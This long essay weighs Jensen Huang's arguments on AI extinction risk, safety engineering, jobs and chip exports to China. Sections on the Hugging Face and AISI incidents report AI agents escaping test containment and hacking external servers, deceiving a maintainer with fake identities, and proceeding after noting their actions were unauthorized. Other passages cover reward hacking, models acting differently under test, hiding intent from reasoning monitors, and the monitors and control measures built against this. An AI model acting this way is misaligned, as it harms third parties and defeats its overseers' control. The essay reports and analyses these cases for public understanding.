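### Software without a will

Huang does give one reason to think the danger itself is small. According to 董, he told Klein that AI is software and algorithms that people have given an objective, and that it has no will of its own. If that is right, AI would have no desire to get rid of us.

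The people he is answering, though, assume only that a system is good at finding ways to reach an objective, not that it has a will. Staying switched on and having more money or computing power help with almost any objective, so a capable system may pursue them without anyone telling it to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it would have a reason to prevent that even if it had no feelings.

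Huang partly accepts this. When Klein asked him about OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, Huang defined alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. People only have to set those limits because software will otherwise use any method that works, even if, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it has no will.

Narayanan makes a stronger version of Huang's point. On The Ezra Klein Show in October (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026), he argued that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for people to know roughly how to deal with it. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Kapoor, distinguishes being clever from being able to do damage. What an AI system can do depends on the access people give it, and they can limit that access as they do with employees and factory machines. If they keep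 doing so, even a very intelligent system has no way to kill everyone.

I think this is the best argument on Huang's side, but it depends on people continuing to hold back, and Huang's business plan assumes that they won't.

According to 董, Huang told Klein that computers will soon serve hundreds of billions of AI agents, and agents are useful because they have access to email, money and other people's software.

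### The record of failed predictions

Huang told Klein that the track record of people who warn about AI "is literally horrible." According to 龙, he listed examples at the All-In Summit. They included predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. He also said people had called GPT-2 and Llama 3 too dangerous to release.

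The list is less damaging than it sounds. The forecast about entry-level jobs resembles Amodei's, but Amodei allowed up to five years from May 2025, so it is too early to call it a failure. The forecast about code came true late, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. GPT-2 is his best example. OpenAI held back the full model in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce fake text, such as spam and propaganda, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI did not predict that GPT-2 would end the world.

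Huang also leaves out the forecasts that underestimated AI. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Hinton misjudged radiology, but he also worked for decades on neural networks when most of his field had given up on them, and much of Nvidia's present business exists because he was right.

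A bad record is a reason to trust a forecaster less. But if Hinton's mistakes led someone to cut his 10% estimate by a factor of ten, it would still be 1%, ten times the 0.1% that came to 8 million expected deaths. People can also only ever see extinction forecasts fail, because nobody would survive to see one come true. They would have seen those failures whether the danger had been large or small.

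Huang would rather learn from accidents that have happened. According to 虎嗅, he told the All-In audience that companies should find the root cause of each incident and build the lesson into their procedures. Aviation became safe this way, but the method can't work for an accident that ends humanity, because no one would be left to learn from it.

### Does the fear do harm?

Huang also argues that the warnings themselves do harm. He told Klein that they could scare young people out of going to college by making them expect AI to take the jobs they were studying for. In May he said that such talk could create shortages of critical workers, as Ma reported, and in July he told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the ones people warned about. He also says the warnings hurt the industry, and Scribner quoted him as saying that alarmists shouldn't assume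 they are "doing a social good".

He may be right that this happens, but he has offered no figures on enrolment or hiring to show how much. His examples also don't address the risk of extinction. A student who drops a degree because she expects no job afterwards is reacting to predictions about employment, and those could be false even if the warnings about extinction are true.

Whether warnings about AI do more harm than good depends on the probability of extinction, which Huang declines to take seriously. If the risk is one in a billion, it amounts to eight expected deaths, and badly frightening a single town could do more harm than that. If it is 0.1%, and the warnings lead labs and governments to reduce it by a tenth, they save 800,000 lives on average, and some lost college places look minor by comparison. So Huang has to show that the fear is misplaced before he can use the harm it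 does as an argument against the warnings.

His complaint does fit warnings that lead to no action, since these do harm without any benefit. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for not saying what anyone should do. Amodei has been more specific, proposing that independent evaluators check the labs against common safety standards, as Hong noted. Huang also supports outside auditors.

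## Is AI safety an ordinary engineering problem?

Huang likes auditors because he thinks AI safety is the kind of work chip companies already do. In his view, a lab should fix whatever failed and test again before it sells anything. He gave his longest explanation in an interview with Ezra Klein, published by the New York Times on 23 September 2026. Klein raised a hard case from July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia has since bought.

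### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI tests its models on hacking puzzles to learn how dangerous they might be. In July, agents worked on the puzzles in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set of 898 puzzles included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those puzzles went looking for the answers. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service and then used it to reach the internet. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face's servers and taken some private data.

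METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study how AI systems misbehave, investigated the breach with OpenAI's help. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

Much of this achieved nothing. Most of the agents had already found the right answer to their puzzle by cheating. According to their written reasoning, they carried on because the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that.

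OpenAI had also missed chances to stop its agents. The first message dates from 12 May, and one internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what the messages meant, so they repaired the service and let testing resume. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

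### Containment and alignment

Huang told Klein that the breach exposed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. Containment means isolating a system under test so that it cannot affect the outside world. By alignment, he means making clear to a program what it must not do in pursuit of its goal. According to 虎嗅's Chinese digest of the interview, he said an agent pursues whatever its makers reward, so it will take the most direct route if they define the goal incompletely. He also saw nothing mysterious in agents working together. Programmers have managed cooperating processes for decades, and they talked about "spawning" and "killing" them long before anyone called a process an agent.

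OpenAI's findings support Huang on containment, and most of the safeguards involved resemble airline safety practice. OpenAI's monitoring system reads the reasoning that models write out as they work. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. OpenAI also found that giving the agents the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT can make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It has since tightened its isolation and made monitoring compulsory when it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

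Stricter isolation limits what testers can learn, though, because they sometimes have to give agents real access to find out what they would do with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately runs some tests with the open internet available and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and had invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI changed its test procedures and spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk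 shifts* (MLex, 2026). A leading lab and a government testing body had both lost control of agents in the same month.

Huang's account of alignment is too simple, though he is right about how the fault arises. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received a high score. One training run reinforced such attempts, and they became more common as it went on.

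But his remedy, telling software what is off limits, assumes that the agents lacked this information, and several had it. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal still needed a solution. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm, paused, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." A longer list of forbidden methods would not have stopped an agent that had already written down the limit and crossed it. OpenAI is now trying to change how its models behave by rewarding them in training for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible.

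When Klein asked what labs should do if they don't know how to align a system, Huang said, "Don't ship the product." Klein pointed out that OpenAI hadn't shipped this one. Huang replied that the lab should find the root cause and improve its process. He added that if labs could not contain their experiments at all, they would have to close.

### Nvidia's safety software

Five days later Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, which more than 100 organisations support. According to Hong, its OpenShell component runs each agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials, and its Sentry component watches from separate Nvidia processors and can cut an agent off within milliseconds. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that it "could have stopped the breach" if frontier labs had been using it for model evaluation early on.

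That is plausible, since OpenAI says much the same of its own idle monitors, but nobody has demonstrated it. OpenAI had tested the isolation that failed, and the agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Nvidia's software may have such flaws too. Putting the monitor on separate hardware is still an improvement, because an agent can't easily tamper with a machine it has no access to. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that Nvidia chose this design because agent safety cannot depend only on a model following instructions. This is a sensible rule for building the software, but in adopting it Nvidia also concedes that alignment is not yet reliable.

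### How engineers check a chip

A chipmaker can't easily correct a mistake in silicon after manufacture. It usually has to make the chip again, which takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars. In 1994 Intel recalled its Pentium processor, at a cost of $475 million, because a few missing entries in a table made it get roughly one division in nine billion slightly wrong. Engineers therefore write a specification of what the chip must do and check the design against it before manufacture, a step called verification. They simulate the design on enormous numbers of inputs and compare the results with a trusted reference.

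Engineers can't test every input to a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. There are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that checked a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years. For parts like this, engineers instead prove mathematically that the circuit always gives the right sum, which is possible because "the sum of two numbers" has an exact definition.

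Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to reverse, and said the compute they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. No company accounts or published studies support these percentages. A long-running survey of chip designers by Wilson Research Group has usually found that verification takes somewhat more than half of a project's time, so Nvidia's 80% is high, though believable for some of the largest chips ever made.

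Taken literally, Huang's numbers would also require labs to slow capability research considerably, a consequence he did not mention. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 80 for capability and 20 for checking. If checking grew tenfold to 200 units and made up 80% of the total, only 50 units would be left for capability. Capability work would shrink by more than a third while the lab's compute grew two and a half times. To reach 80% checking without cutting capability work, the lab would need 400 units. That would take 14 months if its compute doubled every seven months, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's compute. Huang was speaking loosely, however, and he mixed "effort" with "compute".

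He used to say that this work was already under way. He told Joe Rogan that models had become 100 times more capable and that the extra computing power was going into reasoning and self-correction, according to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*. Goldman Sachs reported an older version of his argument, that developing AI faster would make it safer, partly through techniques that tie a model's answers to known documents. Such techniques reduce mistakes, but they do less about an agent that reasons well towards the wrong goal. OpenAI says that the agents mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach were using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

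Since July OpenAI has moved in the direction Huang wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Altman, telling a journalist that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI also paused training of a forthcoming model for two weeks and has kept a larger run on hold. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) that OpenAI had spent more than three million GPU-hours analysing the agents' transcripts. Three million GPU-hours is six hours of work for half a million chips.

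### Why a trained model is harder to check

Developers don't write a model's behaviour the way engineers write a chip's logic. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well on examples, and developers then have to find out what it does. They can write rules, such as not attacking other people's computers, but they can't define "attack" for every case as exactly as they can define a sum. Huang might reply that no engineer understands every transistor in a modern chip either, a point he made to Klein in another context. Chip engineers manage because they can check each block against its specification and then rely on it, but a model has no separate blocks with specifications to check.

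Without a specification, developers rely on sampling. If a model misbehaves at a rate p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 runs without misbehavior show with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves less than about once in a thousand runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at a rate of one in a thousand, dozens would still have been attackers. The same limit applies to Nvidia's chips wherever engineers simulate a design rather than prove it correct.

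The calculation also assumes that a model, like a chip, will behave after a test as it did during it. But models increasingly seem to respond to the test itself, as the agents did when they read up on OpenAI's grader. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, tried to cheat so often that METR could not measure its abilities with confidence.

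In October, AISI replayed its own incident with Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that had attacked the open-source project (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who only asked questions would have passed it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better training may have made them safer, or they may behave well when they detect a test, and the attack rate alone can't show which.

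Engineers have dealt before with systems that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an emissions test and ran cleanly only during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The lesson for AI is to monitor systems in real use as well as in the laboratory, which Huang's approach allows for. But investigators could find Volkswagen's cheating software in the code because engineers had written it on purpose, and they would have no such code to find if a model learned to behave differently in tests.

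Tests that find no problems are still useful. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage research. They found no confirmed case, though some models often refused the work. The July incident involved a different task and doesn't contradict their results, but it shows that passing one kind of test guarantees little about another.

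Training an AI model to stop misbehaving can also teach it to hide the misbehaviour, whereas fixing a bug in a chip doesn't make the chip better at concealing the next one. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model trained on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent.

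This matters a great deal for OpenAI's repairs, which rely heavily on reading what models write as they reason. That works only while models report their reasoning honestly, so Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure on that reasoning in training. They also found that a weaker model could effectively monitor a stronger one.

### Is recursive self-improvement anything new?

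The gap between testing and certainty worries people more because models improve quickly. Many of them fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Huang told Klein that computing has always advanced this way. Software helps engineers design a computer, the new computer runs better software, and that software helps design the next computer. An agent can do something similar by reviewing its work, saving the methods that succeeded and supplying data to train its successor. He agreed that this is happening and that the cycle is getting faster.

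According to 龙, he had described recursive self-improvement in more detail at the All-In Summit, as a set of reasonable techniques that include practice with rewards and small add-ons that improve a model without retraining all of it. He complained that people had turned the term into a weapon to suggest a technology spiralling out of control. His safeguard is that a company can let its models improve internally as much as it likes but must test the result before anyone else uses it.

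The history is right, and Nvidia could not design a modern chip without the previous generation. But people did the research at every step of the older cycle, which limited its speed. That limit loosens as AI takes over more of the research. It doesn't disappear, because experiments still need chips and time however quickly AI proposes them, and research with vague goals is harder to automate than work with a clear measure of success. So the cycle could speed up a good deal without becoming the runaway spiral that Huang objects to.

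Faster research puts pressure on testing even without runaway AI progress. Suppose a lab spends nine months developing a model and three months checking it. If AI halves the development time and checking still takes three months, checking grows from a quarter of the cycle to two-fifths. That supports Huang's forecast that verification will take up more of the labs' effort, provided they don't shorten the checks.

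Klein had already pointed to a more serious gap in the release process. A model that writes a lab's code and helps train the next model can do damage long before anyone decides whether to sell it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Huang says that nothing should interact with the outside world until it is ready, but that rule doesn't protect the lab from a model working inside it.

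### Where researchers agree with him

Very few safety researchers would object to Huang's practical advice. Like him, they want far more testing and better isolation, and some have been asking for bigger safety budgets for years. METR has called for thorough root-cause investigations when agents misbehave. The Decoder reported that METR's call follows 44 documented incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or making up results.

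METR defines a root cause more broadly than engineers usually do. It wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular parts of a model's training, as Huang would, but also to establish whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. An engineer examining a failed chip has no reason to ask these questions. Answering them requires access to the model and its records, and OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face breach more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood Research called this an excellent precedent. In aviation, which Huang likes to compare with AI, American crash investigators don't have to rely on such goodwill because they can compel an airline to hand over its records.

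## Will AI destroy jobs?

Huang's disagreement with Amodei about jobs is easier to judge than the one about extinction, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month. By the middle of 2026, those counts showed a healthy American job market overall, which favours Huang, but a weak one for young people in the occupations whose work AI does best, which favours Amodei. This evidence doesn't settle much yet, because Amodei's forecast runs until 2030 and AI is improving quickly.

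### What each man predicted

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He could imagine a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. Axios reported that he and others feared companies would stop advertising new posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally give the remaining work to AI agents.

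Replying in Paris two weeks later, Huang said Amodei believed that AI is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs, and that only Anthropic should therefore build it (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said only Anthropic could build AI safely. Huang himself expected some jobs to become obsolete, but said companies hire more people when they become more productive.

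Huang tends to answer a bigger claim than the one Amodei made. In July 2026 he told Axios that a forecast of losing half of all American jobs was "complete nonsense." Amodei was talking about half of entry-level office jobs, which are a small part of the total, and his worst figure for unemployment was 20%. Both men could therefore be right, though 20% unemployment would still be the highest rate since the 1930s and leave about 34 million Americans out of work.

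Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May he said that if AI does 90% of a job, the 10% left to people will grow to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. That is almost exactly Huang's view. In June he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

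Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* that Amodei had walked back his 2025 prediction. But in June 2026 he gave ABC News the same figures for unemployment and entry-level jobs, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). In September Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market. The one-in-five figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers office workers of every age and rank, so it is not a milder version of the 2025 forecast.

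### A job's purpose and its tasks

Huang thinks Amodei and others confuse a job with its tasks. He says that people do many tasks to achieve a job's purpose, and that AI can take over the tasks while the purpose remains. He told the Milken Institute in May 2026 that he spends all his working time typing and talking, and that although machines now do both better than people, he works harder than ever. Similarly, he says a software engineer's purpose is to solve problems, and writing code is only a task.

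Huang accepts that some jobs consist of little more than one task. According to 虎嗅, he told Klein that AI may take over some call-centre jobs entirely. In May he gave the example of a restaurant worker who takes bookings by phone, though he thought that person could look after diners instead.

Huang and Amodei both distinguish tasks from jobs, and Amodei says he spent five pages of his January essay on the difference. The distinction shows that a job can survive when AI does part of it. It doesn't show how many people will still have that job, or that AI will keep doing only part of it.

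Bank tellers are a good test of whether automation destroys jobs. Cash machines took over their most common task, but the economist James Bessen found that American banks kept employing about as many tellers, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Then customers began doing on their phones what they had gone to branches for, and stopped visiting. The United States had about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2024.

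### What happened to the radiologists

Huang's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. He later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

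The number of practising radiologists in the United States grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, according to a study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. A second study in the journal projected growth of another 26 to 40% by 2055. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) put radiologists' average income at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the real increase was around 9%. Hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025.

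Hinton's advice was clearly bad, and Huang is right that the country would have had a serious shortage of radiologists if students had followed it. But the 12% includes six years before Hinton spoke. It is also modest given that the country's population aged 65 and over, who need the most scans, grew by more than 40% in the same period. In July 2026 Huang gave a much higher number, telling young founders that radiologist jobs had increased by more than 20% in the past few years, according to the Chinese report *英伟达差点破产后* (卜淑情, 2026). At the 2010 to 2022 growth rate, a 20% increase would have taken about 19 years.

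He explains the growth by saying that hospitals had a backlog of patients, so faster reading let them treat more people and hire more staff. Whether that protects jobs depends on how much faster the reading gets. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and AI halves that time. Each scan then needs 30% less of their labour. A hospital with 100 radiologists would have work for 70 if it did the same number of scans, or for 84 if scans rose by 20%. To keep all 100, it would need about 43% more scans, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1.

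The same calculation works for any job. If AI saves a share x of the labour in each unit of output, and output grows by a share g, the number of jobs is multiplied by (1 − x) × (1 + g). As x increases, the growth needed to keep the number of jobs the same rises slowly at first and then very fast.

| Labour AI saves on each unit | Extra output needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
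| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Radiology has stayed near the top of this table. Mousa cites a study which found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. Halving that time would save 18% of their labour, and a 22% increase in scans would offset the saving. Such growth is quite possible, since she reports that imaging per insured patient rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems.

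Hospitals have also let AI do much less than it might be able to do. Most approved tools look for one or a few problems, and insurers and hospitals generally still want a doctor to sign the report. Huang says AI is now "completely superhuman" at studying scans. If so, rules and legal liability are protecting much of radiologists' work, and the past ten years don't show what would happen if hospitals let AI read most scans alone.

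### Human ambition

Huang conceded in 2025 that Amodei's warning would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas and already did all the work humanity would ever need, because more productive companies would then need fewer workers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). He thinks history shows the opposite. Farm machinery did not leave everyone out of work, because people found other things to want and to make.

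Klein asked why AI wouldn't learn the new jobs as well. Huang answered that forecasters leave out human ambition, which nobody can measure in calories or joules. Some people want to get rich, others want to travel or give their children a better life, and he expects these wishes to create more jobs than AI removes.

Ambition makes people want more goods and services, but it doesn't guarantee that they will hire other people to provide them. Americans wanted far more transport in 1960 than in 1915, yet the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million to about 3 million, because engines did the extra work too. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in this way in the 1980s. The farm workers Huang mentions did better than the horses because they could move to factories and offices, where machines could not yet do everything. Amodei's phrase "general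 labor substitute" means that AI will also be able to do whatever jobs workers move to.

Economists have a better answer than Huang's. Even if AI could do everything better than people, there would not be enough chips and electricity to do everything at once. Companies would use them where they earned the most and hire people for the rest. This principle, called comparative advantage, suggests that work would not run out, but not that it would pay well. Nvidia's business is to make computing plentiful, and the more plentiful and cheap it becomes, the less companies will pay people to do what a chip could do.

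Huang's most concrete evidence of new jobs so far is construction work. He told the Milken Institute that building chip plants, computer plants and data centres in the United States had created hundreds of thousands of jobs for the next four or five years. But a finished data centre needs few staff, so many of these jobs will end with the building boom.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence for Amodei's view concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers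 in those occupations rose by 6 to 9%.

A firm that is doing badly might cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers also compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. Employment in the exposed group still fell 13% relative to the other group. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them. Where people mostly use it as an assistant, young workers' employment held up.

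Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and that technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison within firms accounts for this only if the cuts fell equally on all kinds of staff. A company that responded to higher interest rates by hiring fewer junior programmers, while keeping its other entry-level staff, would look as if it had replaced the programmers with AI.

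In a second study, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used data on 285,000 firms and identified those that had adopted AI by their job advertisements for people to build it into the business. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 8% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which is how Axios said the losses would begin.

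When Klein raised the shift towards experienced engineers, Huang told him to wait two years. The first students to spend their whole degree with generative AI have yet to graduate, and he expects companies to want them because they will be skilled at working with agents. Most students who started in autumn 2024 will finish in 2028, so his forecast can be checked then.

It assumes that companies are turning beginners down because they lack AI skills. If companies want fewer beginners because AI does beginners' work, a better-trained graduate will still face fewer openings. Klein also cited research in which students who used AI finished their homework faster and with better marks, then did worse in exams. Huang replied that people lose some skills with every new technology, as they have with long division, and learn to think about larger systems instead. That may be true of experienced engineers,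 but a company hiring a graduate to catch an agent's mistakes needs someone who could have done the work without the agent.

### Studies that find little effect

Other researchers have found almost no effect on the labor market. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They reported that AI users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and that two years after ChatGPT's launch any effect on pay or hours was no bigger than about 1%. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it did when the internet arrived.

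Anthropic, Amodei's company, has produced some of the newest evidence for Huang's view. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not caused a significant rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. McCrory also found no occupation in the government's catalogue of jobs for which Claude handles every task. He does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher in a year's time.

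He saw softer hiring of young people in exposed jobs over the past year. In a paper published in March, he and Maxim Massenkoff had estimated that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant. This slowdown may not show up in comparisons of unemployment between occupations, because American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. Graduates who have never had a job belong to no occupation, so these comparisons miss the people Amodei was most worried about.

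Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the most affected industries, such as marketing, graphic design and customer service. Its previous estimate was 16,000. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, expects AI to displace about 15 million Americans, or 9% of the workforce, over the next decade.

Displacing 15 million people would not necessarily cause mass unemployment. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 1.5 million people a year. If each took six months to find another job, about 750,000 of them would be out of work at any time, which would add less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. To raise the rate from 4.2% to Amodei's 10%, AI would have to put about 20 million people a year out of work, or make finding a new job take far longer. Finding a new job would take longer if AI could also do the jobs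 people moved to next. How long people stay unemployed is therefore a better guide to who is right than the number of layoffs.

### The Remote Labor Index

Most of these studies cover a period when AI agents could do very little paid work alone. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested this in October 2025 with their Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and human judges found the best agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of the projects.

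In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The best score had grown more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

This is awkward for Huang's distinction, because the client wanted the finished project, and the freelancer's tasks were only the way to produce it. If clients gave AI every project it could do as well as a person, freelancers would be left with 58.7% of the work. To keep all the freelancers busy, clients would have to order about 70% more projects, assuming AI was no better at the new ones than the old. But the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, which many office jobs involve every day, and agents still failed on most of the projects.

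The jump makes the earlier employment studies harder to interpret. If agents could complete only one project in forty in late 2025, it is fair to doubt that AI had already put so many young people out of work, although programmers were using AI assistants well before agents could work alone. For the same reason, low unemployment in June 2026 can't show how agents will affect jobs once companies have reorganised around them, as factories slowly did around electricity.

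### Results that would favour each man

Amodei's forecast expires in May 2030 and Huang's forecast about graduates in 2028, so much of the evidence will arrive fairly soon.

| What to measure | Would favour Huang | Would favour Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| American unemployment by May 2030 | Stays near its present level | Reaches 10% without an ordinary recession to explain it |
| Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs | Recovers by 2028 | Keeps falling as AI-trained graduates arrive |
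| Jobs in occupations where AI does most of the work | Grow because customers want much more | Shrink although output grows |
| Time that displaced workers take to find a job | Hardly changes | Lengthens year after year |

AI's effect on jobs may show up first in software engineering, because AI already writes much of the code. Huang said in July that software engineering jobs were growing by 10% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected growth of about 15% for the whole decade from 2024 to 2034, so if his figure is right and the growth lasts, it would be strong evidence for his argument.

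Amodei wants governments to prepare before it is clear how AI will affect jobs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), he proposes better statistics on AI and work, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff, and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. He would add a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if the demand for human labour fell permanently. Huang advises workers to learn to use AI. They could do that and also have wage insurance, which would cost little if Huang turned out to be right about jobs, because it pays out only when people lose wages.

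## Does selling chips to China make AI safer?

Huang thinks Americans will be safer if Chinese developers use American chips, and Amodei thinks selling them the chips is reckless. Huang made his fullest case in April 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview in which they argued about China for 37 minutes. Patel said he was playing devil's advocate and didn't know whether the sales were a good idea.

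Much of the argument depends on how much compute China would have without Nvidia. Huang says China already has plenty, but the best recent estimates are that it makes very little, which weakens most of his case. His call for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other is stronger, because they could do that whether or not Nvidia sold chips to China.

Under current export controls, the American government decides case by case whether China may buy the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, and bars sales of the newer Blackwell line. Since 19 November, suppliers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents a lot of compute to Chinese-owned firms, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies in those five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU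 Remote Access* (2026).

### Why Huang wants to sell

Patel started with Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced a few days earlier. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system whose developers put security first. Patel asked whether America would be in danger if China had enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

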